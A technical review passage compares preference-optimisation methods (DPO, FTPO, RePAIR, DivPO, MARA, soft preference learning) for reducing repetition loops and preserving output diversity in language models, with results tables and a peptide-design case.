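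DPO has no such cut-off. Suppose the rejected token starts 3 logits ahead of a chosen one, and training puts the chosen token 2 logits ahead. With g at its default of 2, FTPO then stops pushing the two apart. The DPO margin at that point is 5, and with β at 0.1, DPO still pushes them apart 76% as strongly as at the start.

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods on the same examples, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 words and phrases. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100. The last column shows how varied the vocabulary was compared with the original model's.

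| Training | Listed phrases suppressed | Writing quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 phrases | 90.2% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 phrases | 80.6% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 74 |

The researchers say DPO lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points, although the drop in these scores is about 5 to 13. Scores for long stories of around 30,000 tokens, which are especially sensitive to repetition, fell from 51 to between 27 and 37 with DPO but stayed between 47 and 52 with FTPO.

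In the DPO experiment, both tokens in each pair followed the same text. In the simplified model of squeezing, the upward and downward parts of the update then cancel for every other token at that position. Vocabulary still shrank by up to a quarter, so the damage probably came from changes to shared parameters that affected other text.

Further tests of FTPO changed one part of the loss at a time. When training pushed the model to favour the chosen tokens in 95% of examples, standard FTPO scored 67.9 for writing and suppressed 85% of the listed phrases. With the cut-off effectively disabled, suppression rose to 98% but the writing score fell to 19.6. Without the limit on the chosen and rejected logits, the writing score was 39.7. Both safeguards were therefore needed to protect writing quality at this level of training. DPO lacks the cut-off, and only β controls how far the model moves from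 the reference model. Raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the damage but also lowered suppression by about 16%.

### Applying single-token correction to loops

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes using FTPO on repetition loops. The developers had a model solve hard mathematics and coding problems at low temperature and looked for any section that repeated at least four times over at least 60 characters. They used the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token and up to 20 of the model's other likely tokens as the chosen ones.

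In an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, the token " the" started 11% of the loops, " So" 5% and "Alternatively" 3%. These tokens are usually harmless, and the developers found that suppressing them too strongly damages reasoning, so they limited how often any one token could appear in the training data.

FTPO cut this model's loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rate under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%. Accuracy on the developers' benchmarks rose in both models. The developers attribute this to answers that loops would previously have prevented. They did not run DPO on the same examples, so the results do not show how much of the improvement depends on FTPO's safeguards.

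The developers usually stopped training early, when the chosen tokens had overtaken the rejected one in only 35% of examples, because longer training often created new loops. Training to that point typically reduced loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Even a successful round could expose other tokens that started loops elsewhere, so the developers sometimes generated new examples from the corrected model and trained again.

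Lee and colleagues did compare a method of this kind with DPO, on models they had pruned. Pruning removes some of a model's parameters to make it smaller, and it had raised the share of repetitive outputs from 26.6% to about 63% under greedy decoding. Their method, RePAIR, finds where a loop begins and uses the text before that point as the prompt. The pruned model's loop is the rejected continuation, and the original model writes the chosen one. The loss is

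max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

Here ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average −log p per token over the chosen and rejected continuations, and m is the required gap between them. The loss covers each continuation from the start of the loop to the end, so it is less narrowly targeted than FTPO. Like FTPO, it has a cut-off, since it is zero once the gap reaches m.

In a pruned Llama 3.1 8B, repeats made up 9.7% of 4-grams after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.5% after DPO and 5.5% after RePAIR, compared with 1.1% in the human text. DPO achieved about three-quarters of RePAIR's reduction. Perplexity on human text rose from 23.1 to 23.3 with DPO and to 23.7 with RePAIR. The two losses differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show whether starting at the loop, stopping at a fixed gap or some other feature gave RePAIR its slightly larger reduction in repeats.

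FOCUS, the other method in the paper, does not use pairs. It is a form of distillation, in which the pruned model learns to match the original model's probabilities. Ordinary distillation gives little weight to tokens the original considers very unlikely, so the pruned model can give them too much probability. FOCUS multiplies each token's contribution by

q^β + (1 − q)^γ

where q is the original model's probability for the token. This gives more weight to tokens that the original considers very likely or very unlikely. It cut the share of outputs dominated by a repeated phrase from 7.3% to 1.7%, and adding RePAIR cut it to 0.6%. A judge model preferred FOCUS and ordinary distillation equally often, however, so less repetition did not by itself make the text better overall.

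### What decides whether DPO cures or causes repetition

DPO can reduce looping only if the preference pairs consistently mark it as a fault. Liquid AI labelled any looping response as rejected, however the judge rated it. Zhao and colleagues only kept heavy repetition out of the chosen responses. That was evidently not enough, because their models still became far more repetitive.

The likelihood of the rejected response under the model probably matters too. In the GPT-2 experiment, the rejected responses were the model's own greedy outputs, so training pushed down likely tokens and should have caused little squeezing. Squeezing is a greater risk with off-policy pairs, whose rejected responses are often unlikely. Artificial loops are an intermediate case, because the model might not have started them but self-reinforcement makes their later repeats likely. This explanation fits the results,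 but no experiment has varied only the likelihood of the rejected response and counted loops.

The two responses in a pair should differ only in repetition. The byte-level model learned to skip its reasoning because the chosen responses contained less of it. Length is hard to match because a loop usually runs to the length limit. A response cut off at the limit has no end token, so DPO raises the probability of stopping after the chosen response without lowering it after the rejected one. This avoids the conflict of raising and lowering the same token's probability, which led Meta to mask end tokens when training Llama 3, but it could also make answers too short.

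The clearest evidence about the loss comes from the FTPO tests, because they changed one part at a time. Training did the most damage when it kept separating the chosen and rejected tokens after the chosen ones had already become more likely. Developers who use standard DPO can limit this damage by stopping early, raising β or fine-tuning on good responses first, but stopping early and raising β also limit how much repetition they remove.

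A fixed set of pairs also cannot include loops that training creates. Liquid AI found such loops only by testing the corrected model and generating new examples from it. So even when training on fixed pairs has removed the loops they contain, developers need to check the new model's outputs for others.

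## Do methods that preserve diversity also prevent repetition?

Developers can also try to keep a model's responses varied, so that it is less likely to overuse particular phrases. Several versions of DPO aim to do this, and in tests they made a model's answers differ more from one another. Few of these tests also measured repetition within individual answers, which can change independently of repetition across answers.

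### Why DPO's target can be narrow

In the ideal model behind DPO's loss, a response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward / β). The table applies this formula to three made-up good responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Ideal model, β = 1 | Ideal model, β = 0.1 | Ideal model, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 50% | 46% | 15% | almost 0% |
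| B | 1.0 | 30% | 34% | 68% | 99.997% |
| C | 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 17% | 0.003% |

With β at 1, the ideal model hardly differs from the reference model. With β at 0.01, it writes B almost every time, although the other two responses are nearly as good. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that developers cannot simply raise β to avoid this, because a high β also stops the model from learning the preferences.

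The size of the rewards matters as much as β, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In DPO, that size depends on how consistently judges prefer one response to another. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two responses that the reference model finds equally likely. If 80% of judges prefer the first and β is 0.1, the ideal model writes it 99.9999% of the time, because the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1.

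Even a slight preference grows in this way. If 55% of judges favour one of two synonyms, the ideal model uses it 88% of the time. This would make answers more alike without making any single answer loop.

### The case that common settings favour collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a model can lose diversity by solving the training problem correctly. They compare two responses by the ratio of their probabilities in the ideal model:

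log[π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, only their rewards determine which becomes more likely. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β for DPO at 0.01 to 0.1, so this part of the argument applies less strongly to DPO unless the rewards are far apart.

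If two responses have equal rewards, β has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities. A good response that the reference model rarely writes will therefore stay rare compared with an equally good one that it writes often.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number, either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts such a complete collapse only if the starting model almost never wrote the other number, so the training process may have narrowed the outputs further.

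*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how this could happen on harder tasks. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a small β can set a target distribution that the model can't represent. The model's closest approximation may give nearly all its probability to a few correct answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the ideal model gives some probability to every response that the reference model could write. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which appears to contradict this argument. But that probability can be very small. With β at 0.01, response C in the table would appear about three times in 100,000 answers.

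GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the reward of every response above a quality threshold:

adjusted reward = r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Here z is the response above the threshold with the highest probability under the reference model. The adjustment cancels the differences between the reference model's probabilities for the good responses, so the ideal model produces them all equally often. With a threshold of 0.8, each response in the table would have a probability of one third at any value of β. On the number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

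### Choosing rare good responses over common poor ones

DivPO, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss and changes only how developers select the pairs. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of responses, and a reward model scores them. A setting called ρ determines which responses are eligible. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, any response scoring at least 7 can be the chosen one, and any response scoring 3 or less can be the rejected one. DivPO chooses the most unusual response in the top group and rejects the most typical one in the bottom group. Developers can measure how unusual a response is by its probability under the model, by how rare its words are, or by asking another language model.

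In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The model gave the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The table gives the number of distinct values as a share of the valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. DivPO used word rarity as its measure of diversity here.

| Training | Distinct values | Valid outputs |
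|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO, fresh pairs | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The first row is hard to compare with the others, because names have fewer chances to recur when there are fewer valid outputs. The untrained model produced about 1,100 distinct values per attribute and DPO on fixed pairs produced about 2,000, so these figures don't show that DPO on fixed pairs reduced diversity. DPO on fresh pairs clearly did, since it produced only about 850 distinct values from more than twice as many valid outputs as the untrained model.

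Lanchantin and colleagues explain that as a model's outputs become less varied, so does the data it generates for its own training. Fresh sampling, the usual remedy for off-policy data, can therefore make a model's answers more alike. The effect may be unusually strong here because the task used a single prompt. DivPO with fresh pairs avoided the problem, scoring 45.6 percentage points higher than DPO on diversity and slightly higher on quality.

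In a second task, the model wrote five keywords for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. The researchers then had the untrained Llama model turn each list into a one-paragraph story. Stories based on DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their quality score was about 2% lower.

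These tests provide little evidence about loops, because the personas and keyword lists were very short and the models trained with DivPO did not write the stories. In theory, DivPO could reduce loops in longer answers, because its rejected responses are typical of what the model writes, which should limit squeezing.

### Giving unusual responses more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, change how much each pair counts. They define a response's deviation, δ, as its average distance from the other responses to the same prompt, and multiply the DPO loss by the deviation of the chosen response:

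loss = −δ⁺ · log σ(β · m)

A pair whose chosen story has a deviation of 0.6 counts three times as much as one whose chosen story has a deviation of 0.2. The method needs at least three responses per prompt, because two responses are always equally far from each other. The weight applies to the whole pair, so it also strengthens the push against the rejected response and does not directly protect against squeezing.

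The training data came from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to shared prompts, and readers' votes were used to measure quality. The pairs were therefore off-policy but not synthetic. According to The Decoder's news article *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the method made texts 23% more diverse and lowered their quality score by 5%.

Chung and colleagues report that their best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was about as diverse as a set of human-written stories and wrote about as well as GPT-4o. Quality dropped when there were too few stories per prompt, but using better stories or slightly changing the loss could prevent this. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds weights for novelty, surprise and quality to the same loss.

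### Separating entropy from the KL penalty

The KL penalty combines two quantities. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses, and cross-entropy is high when it writes responses that the reference model finds unlikely:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · entropy(π) − β · cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

Because β multiplies both, developers cannot encourage variety without also holding the model closer to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues therefore give entropy its own weight, α, in a method called soft preference learning. Its DPO-style loss is

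loss = −log σ(α · log[π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)] − β · log[π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)])

When α equals β, this is ordinary DPO. A larger α raises each response's probability in DPO's ideal model to the power β/α and rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the probabilities of A, B and C in the first table change from 15%, 68% and 17% to 24%, 51% and 25%. In the example with judges split 80 to 20, setting α to 1 would make the model's outputs match that split.

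Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. The same formula supports both accounts, because the penalty limits the effect of reward only weakly when β is small and keeps the model close to the reference when β is large. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which gives rare successes more weight.

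Soft preference learning acts like a temperature setting for whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, so a high setting can introduce errors throughout a long text. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and compared 100 short stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model's stories often reused the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made them more varied but also produced many non-words. Soft preference learning, with α at twice β, also made the stories more varied, with much less damage to the text.

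Quality still fell when α was very high, and the best settings lay between ordinary DPO and an α of 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that mistaken labels may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training data, and exaggerating the majority view can cancel out some of their errors.

In the ideal model, the method never changes which of two responses is more likely, so it can weaken a preference for loops but can't reverse it. If DPO has made a loop 100 times as likely as a good answer, setting α to twice β would reduce that factor to 10, but the loop would still be more likely.

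More entropy is not always desirable either. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) separates the same two terms to make DPO concentrate more on the likeliest kinds of response. It argues that a model that spreads its probability too widely may write text that falls between good responses and to which the reference model assigns low probability.

### Repetitive peptides

In *Improving Inverse Folding for Peptide Design with Diversity-regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tried to fix a repetition problem in ProteinMPNN, a model that proposes a sequence of amino acids to fold into a given shape. For peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, the model tends to produce repetitive sequences that do not fold correctly.

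The researchers used fixed synthetic pairs. ProteinMPNN wrote four sequences for each of 211,402 shapes, and a second model, OpenFold, predicted how each sequence would fold. They ranked the sequences by TM-score, which measures how closely two shapes match, and formed about 1.27 million pairs. They trained for 20 passes over this data with the loss

loss = −log σ(β · m − α · [d(y⁺) − d(y⁻)])

Here d(y) is the average share of positions at which a sequence differs from others the model has recently written for the same shape. If the chosen sequence differs more than the rejected one, the margin must grow further to reach the same loss. With α and β both at 0.1, the margin would need to be 0.3 larger if the chosen sequence differs at 50% of positions and the rejected one at 20%.

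The diversity term needs fresh samples even though the preference pairs are fixed. Park and colleagues found that the variety of sequences for a given shape in the original data did not predict how varied the trained model's sequences would be for that shape.

They tested the models on 50 shapes that OpenFold predicted and 173 shapes from laboratory experiments. They measured diversity as the average share of positions at which two sequences for the same shape differ.

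| Model | TM-score, predicted shapes | Diversity, predicted shapes | TM-score, laboratory shapes | Diversity, laboratory shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| With DPO | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| With diversity-regularised DPO | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

Ordinary DPO improved the match but made the sequences more alike. The diversity term reversed the loss of diversity without lowering the TM-score. The researchers set β to 0.5 for ordinary DPO and 0.1 for the regularised version so that both models would move about equally far from the starting model. A stronger diversity term, with α at 0.5, lowered both diversity and the TM-score.

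The result may not carry over to language models. ProteinMPNN fills in the positions of a sequence in random order, so it can write different sequences for the same shape even at temperature 0. Park and colleagues found that the diversity term worked by making the model's choices depend more on this order. Most language models write from left to right, so they lack this source of variety. When the researchers rewarded the entropy of the output directly, entropy rose, but diversity at temperature 0 did not.

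The main measure of success also doesn't capture the original problem, repetition within a sequence, because it compares sequences with each other. If two sequences each consist of a single repeated amino acid, but a different one, they differ at every position. Their diversity is therefore 100%, even though both are as repetitive as possible. This means the diversity scores in the table cannot show how much repetition the diversity term removed. Park and colleagues did plot the share of non-repeating amino acids within sequences, but only while analysing a separate change to the reward.

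### Varied outputs can loop, and loop-free outputs can be alike

Zhao and colleagues measured repetition across outputs and within them, before and after DPO. Exact duplicates across outputs became even rarer, but individual outputs became far more repetitive. Decoding methods with equally diverse outputs can also loop at very different rates. In Holtzman and colleagues' comparison, beam search and top-k sampling at temperature 0.7 had the same Self-BLEU score, but beam search looped about three times as often.

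A model can also lack diversity without getting stuck in long loops. In the persona test, almost every output from the model trained with DPO on fresh pairs was a valid record with three short fields, which leaves no room for a long loop. Yet the same names, cities and jobs recurred across outputs.

The two kinds of repetition can still share a cause. If training concentrates probability on a few continuations, a model may both reuse the same openings and get stuck in the same phrases. A method that spreads probability more widely could reduce both. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with DPO to write prompts settled on repetition, while an iterative variant that penalised outputs from earlier rounds found other strategies.

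Methods can also rank differently on different measures of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' requests to chatbots and tested it on creative questions. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning (RLOO) with the better of two versions of MARA. The n-gram score measures variety of wording, and the semantic score measures variety of meaning.

| Training | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
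|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Both methods made the wording more varied, while the semantic score fell. MARA also increased the number of distinct kinds of answer, so even the two measures not based on wording gave different results. A developer who tracked only n-grams would have concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more diverse.

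Some newer methods therefore target meaning directly. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes training on groups of responses and rewarding both quality and differences in meaning within each group. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses instruction tuning to teach a model to insert marked passages that resemble the freer writing a model produces before post-training. People rated the resulting stories as more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases.

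*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories become less varied in how they open and how their emotional tone develops, even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. A model could then vary its words and avoid every loop while still beginning most of its stories the same way, which is a reason to look beyond general scores.
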